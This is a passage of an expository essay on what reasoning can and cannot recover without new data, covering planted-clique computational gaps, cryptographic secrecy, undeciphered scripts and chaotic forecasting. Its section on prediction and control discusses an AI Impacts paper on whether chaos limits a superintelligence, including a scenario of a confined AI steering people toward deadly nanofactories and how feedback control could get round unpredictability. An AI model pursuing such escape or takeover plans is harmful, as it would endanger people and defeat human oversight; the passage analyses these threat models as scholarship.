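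Kunisky and Mao also show what extra computation buys. Their own method counts small patterns of links and reaches 0.33√n, about 330 people, in a time that grows roughly as n^2.37 with the matrix multiplication available in September. To go further, a program can guess two members of the group and look only at the people whom both of them know. A quarter of the network remains, but if the guess was right the whole group is still there, and so it is twice as conspicuous relative to the square root of the network's size. A random guess is right about once in n attempts, up to a constant. Each halving of the group therefore multiplies the work by as much as a million. For a group of about 76 people the earlier methods needed on the order of 10³⁰ steps, and the new one needs about 10²⁵. (These theorems describe networks growing without limit, so the figures for a million people are only a guide.)

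More computation can therefore reduce the number of people a reasoner must observe from 1,000 towards 40, but each further reduction takes much more computation, and no amount can reduce the number below the limit set by chance.

### How firm the upper end is

Nobody has proved that a fast method for much smaller groups is impossible. The planted clique conjecture, in the form given in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, is that for some α > 0 no polynomial-time method (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n) can reliably find a group of n^(1/2−α) members.

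Researchers support the conjecture by ruling out families of methods. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* explains that all methods based on low-degree polynomials of the network's links fail when the group is much smaller than √n. This family includes counting triangles, which has degree three, and most of the tools that work on similar problems.

Evidence of this kind has misled people before. *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives the example of finding a hidden pattern of p unknowns in noisy four-way tables of numbers. An analysis of "statistical query" methods, which use only noisy averages of the data, suggested that about p³ samples were needed for symmetric tables and p⁴ for others. Yet a fast method based on eigenvalues and similar quantities needs only about p². For 100 unknowns, that is ten thousand samples rather than a million or more. In principle, a number of samples proportional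 to p would be enough, which is still far fewer than the fast method needs.

Gaps also depend on whether the number of unknowns grows with the data. They are typical when it does, as in genetics or large networks, and tend not to appear in the classical setting, where a few unknowns stay fixed as samples accumulate.

### A gap that closed

*Polynomial-Time MIMO Detection at the Maximum-Likelihood Threshold* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) closed one such gap. A radio receiver has to recover N signs, each plus or minus one, from N measurements, each a known random mixture of all the signs plus noise. An exhaustive search tries all 2^N combinations and picks the one that fits best. For large N, it succeeds once the signal-to-noise ratio reaches 2 ln N. The best earlier proof for a fast method required a ratio of 4 ln N. The paper proves that a fast method can also succeed at 2 ln N, and that at slightly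 lower ratios even the exhaustive search fails. For 1,000 signs, the fast method's requirement drops from 27.6 to 13.8.

The method makes a rough estimate by solving a set of linear equations, rounds each value to plus or minus one, and then keeps flipping whichever single sign most improves the fit. For 1,000 signs this takes about a billion arithmetic operations, while the search has 2^1,000 combinations to check. The threshold is on the strength of the signal rather than the number of samples, but taking more samples can partly make up for a weaker signal. Averaging two runs of the same measurements doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, so halving the required ratio also halves the number of runs needed.

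Two AI models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, proved the result. Papailiopoulos posed the problem, directed several rounds of simplification and checked the mathematics. The models did not invent the method. Engineers had studied close relatives of it since the 1990s, and calculations borrowed from physics had already pointed to 2 ln N, but no one had proved that the procedure always reaches the answer. Part of the apparent gap between thought and data therefore existed because people did not know what their own tools could do. No one knows whether the same is true of the planted clique problem, but its gap is far wider than a factor of two.

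### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A more famous barrier fell in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, concerned puzzles made of n on-off switches and a list of rules that each mention at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm that counts the valid settings in

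2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where the O hides a constant factor. The exponent grows a little more slowly than n, and that is enough to refute the hypothesis.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's algorithm using three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. The rules share switch 2, so they can't be counted separately. The algorithm adds a dial T and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The total over all settings then becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts and the total is 3 × 1. The algorithm uses that value and the line's slope, −2, to work back to T = 0, where the total is 5. Larger puzzles give curves, and most of the effort goes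 into keeping the number of dial positions and slopes manageable.

This doesn't speed up anything in practice. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's sharper proof, which uses a different method. For puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, the running time that proof guarantees beats trying every setting only when the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, and nobody could ever write down a puzzle that large.

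*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results which relied on the refuted hypothesis still hold, with a slightly smaller exponent, if we instead assume the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker conjecture from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict. This conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no method solves the three-switch puzzles in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0.

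The planted clique conjecture never relied on it. An exhaustive search for the hidden group in a network of size n takes about n^(log n) steps, far fewer than exponential in n, and whether a polynomial number would be enough is an open question. In *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences* (2020), Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm proposed a stronger version of the conjecture, modelled on the Exponential Time Hypothesis but separate from it. In November 2026, after the refutation, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues based part of the security of an encryption scheme on the hardness of planted clique in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*. They knew of no polynomial-time method for finding groups much smaller than √n.

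The conjecture still stands, though perhaps it is less certain than before. It rests on decades of failed attempts to disprove it and on proofs that particular families of methods cannot succeed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had also survived decades of failed attempts, and it was false. These doubts don't affect the lower end of the gap, so the inspector with the 51 percent coin still has to flip it 27,000 times.

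### What processing can add

The data processing inequality, which limited what the burglar could get from a list of old codes, is the general reason why the lower end never moves. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the data about it, and Z anything that a reasoner computes from Y, with or without random numbers. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof is short. Someone who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so the pair (Y, Z) carries exactly as much information about X as Y does. Z alone cannot carry more than the pair, so it cannot carry more than Y. For the coin, the two sides are equal because the count of heads carries as much information about X as the full record of flips, but most summaries lose some information.

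Havlicek, Docter and Khot (2026) note in *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* that quantum processing cannot add information to an ordinary network, though it might make the hidden group easier to detect. Nobody has yet found an efficient quantum method for the hard range.

The inequality applies only if Z depends on the world through Y alone. Y therefore has to include everything the reasoner observed earlier, such as the pictures of Napoleon that people had seen before they recognised the tiny portrait.

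Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, *epiplexity*, to account for what a program gains from self-play. It measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from a set of data. The data can be described in two parts, a model that runs within a fixed time limit and the extra bits needed to reproduce the data given that model. Epiplexity is the length of the model that makes the total description shortest, and the extra bits are what looks like noise to that observer. For a neural network, a rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the curve of prediction error during training and the curve's final level.

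Under this definition the same data can hold different amounts of structure for different observers, and a calculation can increase it. The Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by a few fixed rules, produces small shapes that travel across the grid. An unlimited observer can ignore the shapes and simply run the rules. A limited one does better to learn what kinds of shape there are and how they move, and may end up with a model longer than the rules themselves. A pseudorandom generator has the opposite effect. It expands a short secret seed into a long string that no fast observer can tell from coin tosses, so a little information looks like a lot of noise. (Ciphers rely on the same trick to hide an answer inside data that contain it.)

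Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation can create information, which is consistent with the inequality. Running the Game of Life for a year would teach a limited mind a great deal about the game, but nothing about whether any real system follows its rules. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the learned structure will help with another task.

### Exchange rates in language models

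Developers can use language models to measure how much computation can substitute for data, because they can fix the amount of text and spend as much computation on it as they like. They normally train a model on most of its text only once or a few times. A large model trained repeatedly on a small text soon overfits, meaning that it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting new text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, tested ways to learn more from 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They made the penalty on large weights about thirty times stronger than usual, used bigger models and more passes over the text, and averaged the predictions of many separately trained models. Together, these changes matched the prediction error of a baseline recipe with 5.17 times as much text. Some of that gain is better described as the result of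 a better prior than of more computation, since the stronger penalty amounts to a stronger preference for simple models.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues based the figure of 5.17 on an extrapolation rather than a comparison of two finished models. They extended fitted curves to estimate the error that the recipe would approach as the models in the ensemble became larger and more numerous. However, they found that a single model one-eighth the size of an ensemble could keep 83 percent of the ensemble's benefit, so the extra computation is needed mainly during training.

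In March 2026, the research company Q Labs claimed a larger, tenfold reduction in data. Its open contest, NanoGPT Slowrun, fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and sets no limit on computation. Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. By the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 100 million tokens would have 5 million parameters, so the ensemble was about 3,600 times the usual size.

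A better-tuned baseline would shrink both factors. A contest that keeps whatever lowers the error on the same test text can also overstate the winners' gains. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, far more than were used here, so the claim that the savings would persist at that scale is an extrapolation. Still, a factor of five or ten is far more than tuning alone is likely to explain, and it means that ordinary training leaves much of the information in a text unused. Nobody knows how much further the factor could rise, because there is no known lower bound for language like the one for the coin.

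## Secrets and contingent facts that reasoning cannot recover

People who design ciphers can decide in advance how much information an intercepted message will give an outsider. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon worked out what a codebreaker with unlimited time could learn from such a message. The paper grew out of a classified 1945 report, which was also the root of Shannon's general theory of information, according to the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015).

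A *one-time pad* is a cipher that gives a codebreaker no information about what a message says. To send STAY, for example, the sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, draws four random letters as a key, say QFMD, and adds the key to the message letter by letter, starting again at A after Z. S (18) plus Q (16) makes 34, which wraps round to 8, or I. The result is IYMB. The recipient has a copy of the key and subtracts it to recover STAY.

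An eavesdropper who tries all 456,976 four-letter keys will come across STAY. But the search also turns up every other string of four letters, each from exactly one key:

| Message | Key that turns it into IYMB |
|---|---|
| STAY | QFMD |
| FLEE | DNIX |
| WAIT | MYEI |

Because every key was equally likely, each message had the same chance of producing the ciphertext (encrypted text) IYMB, so seeing it doesn't change the probability an eavesdropper should give to any message. An eavesdropper who knew the sender's habits and gave STAY a 70 percent chance beforehand still gives it 70 percent. The mutual information between the message and the ciphertext is zero bits.

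Shannon called this perfect secrecy and proved that it requires at least as many keys as possible messages, because every message must be able to produce any given ciphertext, and each needs a different key to do so. The pad for a long letter is therefore about as long as the letter. Shannon also noted that the sender can hide whether there is a message at all by encrypting a blank when there is nothing to say.

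The proof fails if the sender uses a pad twice. Subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. That difference supplies up to 4.7 bits per letter (the base-2 logarithm of 26), while two English texts together contain only about 3 bits per letter, so a long enough stretch usually determines both messages. Soviet officials reused pads in the 1940s, which allowed American codebreakers in the VENONA project to read some of their messages. *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems* uses this case as an example.

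### How much ciphertext settles the reading

Most ciphers use a short key for long messages. A codebreaker can often rule out wrong keys because most strings of letters are not sensible text. Shannon demonstrated this with a cipher that shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. The message began "creases to". After three letters, four readings were still fairly likely. After four letters, two were, and a perfect reasoner would have chosen the wrong one, which was ahead by 63 percent to 37. After five, only the right reading was left.

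Pommerening, in *Unicity Distance*, gives a short derivation of the general rule. A letter could carry 4.7 bits, but in English text it carries only about 1.5. The remaining 3.2 bits are redundancy. Of all strings of r letters, then, only a fraction of about 2^(−3.2r) make sense, and a codebreaker who tries h keys can expect about h × 2^(−3.2r) sensible readings by accident. That number falls to one when

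r = log₂(h) / 3.2.

This length is the *unicity distance*, after which only one sensible reading normally remains. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, in any of 26! ways, so its key contains 88.4 bits. Dividing that by 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter gives about 28 letters. Shannon calculated 27 by a slightly different method, which was consistent with experience of real puzzles. It is usually easy to find several solutions with 20 letters, and there is nearly always just one with 30.

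For a modern cipher with a 128-bit key, the unicity distance is 40 letters, or about eight words, so anyone who intercepts a longer English message has enough information to read it. The message stays secret because finding the key takes too long. A machine trying a trillion keys a second would need, on average, about 400 million times the age of the universe.

However, a cipher with a large number of keys can sometimes be broken without testing them all. Shannon calculated that a machine testing a million keys a second would take trillions of years to try every key of a substitution cipher, yet newspaper readers solve such puzzles with a pencil by noticing which letters are common and improving a partial guess.

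Redundancy in the message matters as much as the length of the key. If the message is a string of random letters, reasoning alone cannot break even the 26-key shift cipher, because all 26 readings look equally random. If the string opens a lock, the codebreaker could try each reading on it, but the result would be a new observation.

### The weaknesses reported in 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are not publishing their methods. They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

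*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes outside experts who suspect that the affected systems, which are not named, are widely used public-key systems. In these systems, a user publishes one number and keeps a related one secret. A toy version would publish 8,051 and keep its prime factors, 83 and 97, secret. Anyone who sees 8,051 has all the information needed to find the factors, so the entropy of the secret given the published number is zero. Real systems use far larger numbers and rely on nobody knowing a fast way to compute the secret from the published number.

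A reasoner can break a secret of that sort with new mathematics, without learning anything new about the world. The one-time pad does not have this weakness. A new theorem might speed up the eavesdropper's search through the keys, but the search would still leave all 456,976 four-letter strings as possible messages, including STAY, FLEE and WAIT.

The difference also determines whether messages that nobody can read yet are worth keeping. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If those messages use ordinary ciphers, the collectors already hold the contents and lack only a method of decrypting them. But a stored message encrypted with a one-time pad is worthless to them once both copies of the pad have been destroyed.

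Anthropic and OpenAI say that the findings do not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Those standards also rely on computational limits. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results that researchers reached with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which both sides share a key. Neither affects systems in use. But people trust such designs mainly because attempts to break them have failed, which is also why they trusted the Exponential Time Hypothesis until October.

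### Passwords, conversations and a marble in a bowl

Many secrets were never in any message. A password of 12 characters drawn at random from the 94 on a keyboard has 78.7 bits of entropy, and no insight into its owner reduces that, because the owner's personality played no part in the choice. (A password that someone made up is different, since people reveal their habits in what they write and photograph.)

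Side evidence can reduce the entropy. A person who glimpses the first three characters learns 19.7 bits and still lacks 59. A person who discovers that the "random" password came from a program seeded with the time in seconds needs only about 25 bits to find it among all the passwords the program could have produced in a year. A clever attacker has an advantage in suspecting a pattern that the owner did not know about, but characters from a good physical source of randomness have no such pattern.

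Websites usually store a scrambled fingerprint of each password, so that they can check a login without keeping the password itself. Almost certainly, no other password this short has the same fingerprint, so a thief who copies it has all 78.7 bits needed to identify the password. A fast enough method could then recover the password, which no amount of thought could have done before the theft. At a trillion guesses a second, the search would take about 7,500 years on average.

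Suppose that two farmers talked for ten minutes on a hillside in 1900, and that neither told anyone what they said. Their conversation might have run to 1,500 words, or roughly 11,000 bits at 1.5 bits a letter. A deed in the county archive shows that one farmer sold the other a field the next day. If there was a one-in-ten chance beforehand that they had discussed a sale, and such a deed is 50 times as likely if they had, the odds go from 1:9 to 50:9, or a probability of about 85 percent. The deed makes the topic fairly clear, but nearly all of the 11,000 bits are still missing. A brilliant historian or a language model could write convincing dialogue, but thousands of other dialogues would fit the deed just as well.

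In 1837 Charles Babbage, who designed early computing machines, wrote that "the air itself is one vast library" of everything people have ever said. Modern physics partly supports this. As far as physicists know, the basic laws do not destroy information, so a complete description of every particle would in principle determine the past. But nobody can record every molecule of air, and some of the heat from a past conversation has left the Earth as infrared light that nothing can overtake, so the data available to any real reasoner do not contain the words.

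Some processes erase much more of the past than others. A marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom, so its final position doesn't show which side it came from, though a scratch it left on the way down may. The data processing inequality applies to the whole chain from the event to its surviving traces, the records people make of them, and the conclusions anyone draws. No step can restore information lost in an earlier one, although a new kind of measurement can record more from a trace that still exists.

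### Do past events leave enough traces?

Philosophers of science disagree about how often the past is like the marble without a scratch. In papers from 2001 onwards, Carol Cleland argued that geologists and palaeontologists can recover more of the past than this comparison suggests. She draws on the philosopher David Lewis's idea that an event typically has many later effects, and that small subsets of them are enough to show it occurred. When a baseball breaks a window, for example, it scatters hundreds of splinters, and an investigator needs only a few of them to infer what happened. Scientists who study the past can therefore propose rival explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that fits one of them much better than the others.

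Cleland's main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction contained far more iridium than the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Other researchers then found quartz grains with the marks of a violent shock, and by the early 1990s a buried crater in Mexico of the right age. Each trace pointed to an impact independently, so losing any one of them would not have hidden the event. (Whether the impact alone caused the extinction is a separate question, and the traces of the impact say less about it.)

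Derek Turner replied in 2005 that many questions about the past do not have evidence of this quality. Physicists who cannot decide between two theories can often build an experiment to produce new evidence, but palaeontologists cannot rerun events from the Cretaceous. Turner also pointed out that laboratory scientists can often use background knowledge to work out how to create the evidence they need, while palaeontologists often learn from it that decay, erosion or heat has destroyed theirs. They may then never be able to determine which of two hypotheses is true.

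A calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose an event leaves n traces, each with an independent 1 percent chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 99.996 percent for 1,000 traces but under 10 percent for ten. An asteroid impact leaves billions of traces worldwide, while what one dinosaur did on one afternoon may leave none. The formula also overstates the chance of survival when traces are destroyed together, as when an archive fire burns both the original and the copies, or a sea floor sinks into the Earth's mantle with all its fossils.

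Cleland's argument is strongest for large events described in broad terms, and Turner's for small events and fine details. Neither argument gives a way to tell in advance which questions can never be answered. Calling a question unanswerable requires judging that no useful trace exists anywhere, including traces that nobody has yet thought of as evidence, and people have sometimes made that judgement too early.

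### Stars and dinosaurs

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people might learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars, but would never be able to study their chemical composition. By 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the Sun.

A prism spreads light into a spectrum of wavelengths. Each element, heated in a flame, gives off light at its own set of wavelengths, which appear as bright lines. The spectrum of sunlight has dark lines, and Kirchhoff realised that gases in the Sun's atmosphere absorb the same wavelengths they would emit if they were glowing. A pair of dark lines in sunlight falls exactly where heated sodium has a bright pair, so the Sun contains sodium. Astronomers soon used the same method on other stars.

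Similar instruments existed well before Comte wrote. Joseph Fraunhofer had used them to map more than 500 of the Sun's dark lines in 1814, and by 1823 he had seen lines in the light of several stars. He had also noticed that one dark pair in the Sun's spectrum coincided with a bright pair in the light of a lamp. A better reasoner with the published record of 1835 might have suspected that the Sun and the lamp had a substance in common. But the reasoner would have needed more flame experiments to identify that substance, and many more to identify the other elements. In 1868 astronomers found a bright yellow line in the Sun's spectrum that matched no line known from the laboratory. Norman Lockyer attributed it to a new element, helium, which William Ramsay isolated on Earth in 1895.

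The colour of dinosaurs was Turner's own example of a question that would probably remain unanswered, because pigments decay. Researchers had already seen tiny rounded bodies in fossil feathers under electron microscopes, but took them for bacteria that had fed on the carcass. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues examined a striped feather from the Cretaceous and found the bodies in the dark bands but not in the light ones. Bacteria would not be expected to follow this pattern. The bodies looked like melanosomes, the capsules that hold the pigment melanin in the feathers of living birds.

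In living birds, long melanosomes are usually black and rounder ones reddish brown. In 2010, one team used this pattern to conclude that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had a tail with reddish-brown and pale stripes, and another used it to conclude that *Anchiornis* was mostly black and white with a reddish crest.

Reasoning contributed more here than it did for the stars. The microscopes and some of the images already existed, and the decisive step was recognising that a familiar object had been wrongly explained. But testing the new explanation required a striped fossil, and inferring colours from shapes required measurements from living birds. In a 2016 article Turner admitted that he had lost the bet, but argued that the case matters less to the general dispute than it seems. His argument has some merit, because most dinosaurs are known only from bones and teeth, and some other pigments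 rarely leave a recognisable trace, so the colour of the great majority of species still cannot be determined.

### Scripts that nobody can read

Ancient writing poses the same problem in a form much closer to Shannon's. Linear A, which people on Crete used until about 1450 BC, survives in roughly 7,400 signs on about 1,400 objects. The Indus signs, from cities in what are now Pakistan and north-west India, are about a thousand years older. A standard catalogue from 1977 lists 417 different signs and about 13,000 occurrences, but the inscriptions average around five signs each. Some researchers doubt that the signs record a language.

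If the language behind Linear A were known, there would be plenty of text to decipher it. A script of 90 signs, each standing for one syllable, has 90! possible assignments of sounds to signs, so the key is about 459 bits. If each sign carried two bits of redundancy, which is only a guess, about 230 signs of text would be enough to determine the key. Michael Ventris deciphered the related script Linear B in 1952 under roughly these conditions. He used patterns in the signs to work out which ones shared a consonant or a vowel, guessed a few Cretan place names, and found that the language was an early form of Greek.

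Linear A has the opposite difficulty, because scholars can pronounce much of it approximately, from signs that resemble those of Linear B, but the words match no known language. The unicity distance applies only if the codebreaker can recognise a sensible reading, and nobody can do that for Linear A. Each new word also adds another unknown meaning. A name that occurs once in a list of goods is rather like a letter from a one-time pad, because the rest of the text barely limits what it might be.

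Parts of the Linear A texts do limit what a word can mean. Many lists end with a word that scholars read as *ku-ro*, followed by a number that equals the sum of the numbers above it, so the word evidently means "total". Arithmetic was enough to work this out, without new tablets or knowledge of the language, and a more intelligent reasoner might find many more meanings this way.

For the Indus signs, even the size of the key is uncertain. More than a hundred of the catalogued signs occur only once, and five signs in a row reveal little grammar. Would-be decipherers often let one sign stand for several sounds, or several signs stand for the same sound. Every such choice lengthens the key, so more text is needed to rule out accidental readings. Shannon trusted a solution only if the text was considerably longer than the unicity distance, and considered it "highly suspicious" if the text was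 about that length or shorter. By that standard, a fluent translation of a few short seals is weak evidence that a decipherment is correct, whether a person or an AI produced it.

Computer programs have done well where a related language is available. In 2019 Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Regina Barzilay gave a neural network Greek vocabulary and tested it on Linear B words with known Greek relatives. It matched about two thirds of them correctly. Researchers have not agreed on a related language for Linear A or the Indus signs, so more computing power would help with only part of the problem.

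A translation of an Indus text into a known language would help far more. Scholars can read cuneiform, the script used in Mesopotamia. Indus merchants traded there, so an object with the same text in both scripts may well have existed, but archaeologists have not found one.

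## Limits of forecasting in chaotic and social systems

An undeciphered script is hard to read because too little of the record survives. A forecast can fail even when all the causes of the event already exist, because some are too small to measure.

Physicists call a system *chaotic* if small errors in a description of its present state grow exponentially. An initial error δ₀ grows after a time t to about

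δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which the system magnifies errors. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some intolerable size Δ. Solving for that moment gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so an instrument ten times as precise always adds the same amount of time, (ln 10)/λ, however precise the original was. A better reasoner can reduce the initial error δ₀ somewhat by combining the available measurements well, but this also extends the horizon only logarithmically.

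### A ball among three disks

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, works through an example from pinball. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm, and a ball bounces among them without friction. Imagine two balls approaching a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They strike the curved edge at points whose directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. Bouncing doubles that angle, so by the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk they are at least

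(2L/R) × d = 5d

apart. Every bounce therefore multiplies an error by five or more. An uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one.

A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Making the placement a million times more precise, to the width of an atom, adds about nine more, and a further thousandfold improvement adds about four. Each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by five, so the player loses log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about where the ball is.

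AI Impacts is too strict in treating 12 bounces as the limit in principle. It cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which restricts how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle alone permits a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ m, which would allow some 22 bounces, although roughness in the disks would spoil the forecast much sooner. The correction also shows how strong the general point is, since ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

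### Prediction and control

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that chaos limits what even a superintelligence could do. Skill at many tasks depends on predicting what each choice will lead to, and where chaos makes that impossible, even an unlimited intelligence will soon reach a ceiling. People already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, and chess can be played much better than they play it, but nobody can plan a pinball shot through many bounces. The paper disputes scenarios in which a confined AI makes a remark that changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends in deadly nanofactories, because such a chain would pass through something chaotic at some point.

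Critics replied that good planners don't need predictions of this kind. AI Impacts itself mentions that professional pinball players avoid the part of the table they can't predict by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers. Likewise, people could ask a superintelligence for plans that work in any weather.

An agent can also correct errors as they appear. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within 0.1 mm before each bounce, and a magnet can nudge the ball. By the next disk the error has grown to about 0.5 mm, which the camera can detect and the magnet can correct, so the ball could stay among the disks indefinitely. Fusion researchers use similar fast corrections to confine turbulent plasma. The data-rate theorem in control theory states that the controller must receive information at least as fast as the growing error makes it out of date,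 which here means 2.3 bits per bounce. Control therefore still depends on observation, but a steady supply of crude measurements can replace one impossibly precise measurement at the start.

AI Impacts has shown that no reasoner can predict a chaotic system in detail beyond the system's prediction horizon. This rules out plans, including a hostile AI's, that start a long chain of chaotic events without correcting it later. AI Impacts has not shown that chaos severely limits what agents can achieve, and it doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. The critics have shown that an agent can often get around unpredictability, but not that it always can. Correction requires sensors, a way to act, and enough time to act before the errors grow. Other people may also be watching and resisting.

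### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

For the atmosphere, even the logarithmic formula may overestimate how far ahead forecasts can reach. Errors in a single thundercloud grow much faster than errors in a storm a thousand kilometres wide, and they then spread to larger scales. Each improvement in resolution therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added two days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed four days. Edward Lorenz described a finite horizon of this kind in 1969, and some meteorologists call it the "real" butterfly effect.

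The usual two-week limit on weather forecasts dates from 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days, and extrapolated from that rate. More recent simulations suggest a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

Neural networks trained on about 40 years of weather records now rival the best physics-based models. Forecasters used to think that learning to predict the weather from past records alone was hopeless, and one estimate put the requirement at 10³⁰ years of data. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives several likely reasons for the difference. The estimate was so high partly because it assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day closely resembling today, whereas a network learns a general rule for how weather changes and can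 apply what happened in one region to another. The networks also learn from records that leave out the smallest and fastest motions.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the two-week limit by searching for ideal starting conditions. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network that predicts global weather in six-hour steps. They ran forecasts from 732 start times in 2020, compared each with the weather that followed, and calculated how changing each number in the starting state would change the error. They then adjusted the numbers slightly and repeated the process many times, matching longer and longer stretches of weather. The adjusted states reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and the smallest reduction was 77 percent. Beyond 14 days, the adjustments needed were too fine for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.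 In 61 forecasts with 64-bit arithmetic, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and detectable skill lasted 33 days.

The method uses the following weeks' weather to find the right starting state, so nobody can use it to make a forecast. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in weather records, so a forecaster on the day would have had little reason to prefer that state to the many others that fitted the observations equally well.

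### Bad data or a bad model

A forecast can be wrong because of errors in the starting data or in the model. Adjusting the data until the forecast is accurate does not prove that the data were at fault, since the adjustments may compensate for flaws in the model. When Vonich and Hakim gave the starting states optimized for GraphCast to Pangu-Weather, a network built differently, the error in its four-day forecast fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast.

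Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then left the starting data alone and adjusted the network instead, separately for each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent for adjusting the data. By the tenth day, changing about 90,000 numbers in the network worked about as well as changing the 10.8 million in the starting data. These results therefore don't determine whether the error came from the starting data, the network, or both.

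Vonich and Hakim repeated their search for better starting data, but accepted a change only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and a second network, Pangu-Weather. The resulting data reduced GraphCast's error by 31 percent and Pangu-Weather's by 21 percent. Without this rule, the reductions were 79 and 14 percent. A change that helps both networks is more likely to reflect the real atmosphere, although the two learned from the same records and may share mistakes. When the researchers allowed a different correction to GraphCast itself for each day, its error fell by 87 percent, but a model with that much freedom may simply be fitting the known answer. Vonich and Hakim now say these results cast doubt on their earlier interpretation of the 30-day forecasts as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for longer.

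Another reason for caution, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, is that networks like GraphCast lack the butterfly effect. They trained networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on the complete data, but only the second reproduced the explosive growth of small errors. Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps stays useful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps stays useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse data let a network learn the average effect of small motions without inheriting their errors.

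A model without small-scale chaos is poorly suited to measuring how far such chaos limits forecasts. However, Vonich and Hakim compared their forecasts with a record of real weather, and they suggest that small errors may affect large weather patterns less than theorists supposed. The two-week limit on weather forecasts is less certain than textbooks imply, but nobody has found a way to identify the ideal starting state in advance.

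Forecasters do look further ahead, but they give odds instead of details. In December 2026 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) announced an experimental network that forecasts up to six weeks ahead and matches the skill of its physics-based system from the second week on. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), most of the information in the starting state is still lost after about two weeks. Much of the remaining skill comes from slow, large-scale patterns, such as a pulse of tropical storms that travels around the globe. Four weeks ahead, the network forecast that most of Europe would probably be about 1 °C warmer than normal in Christmas week.

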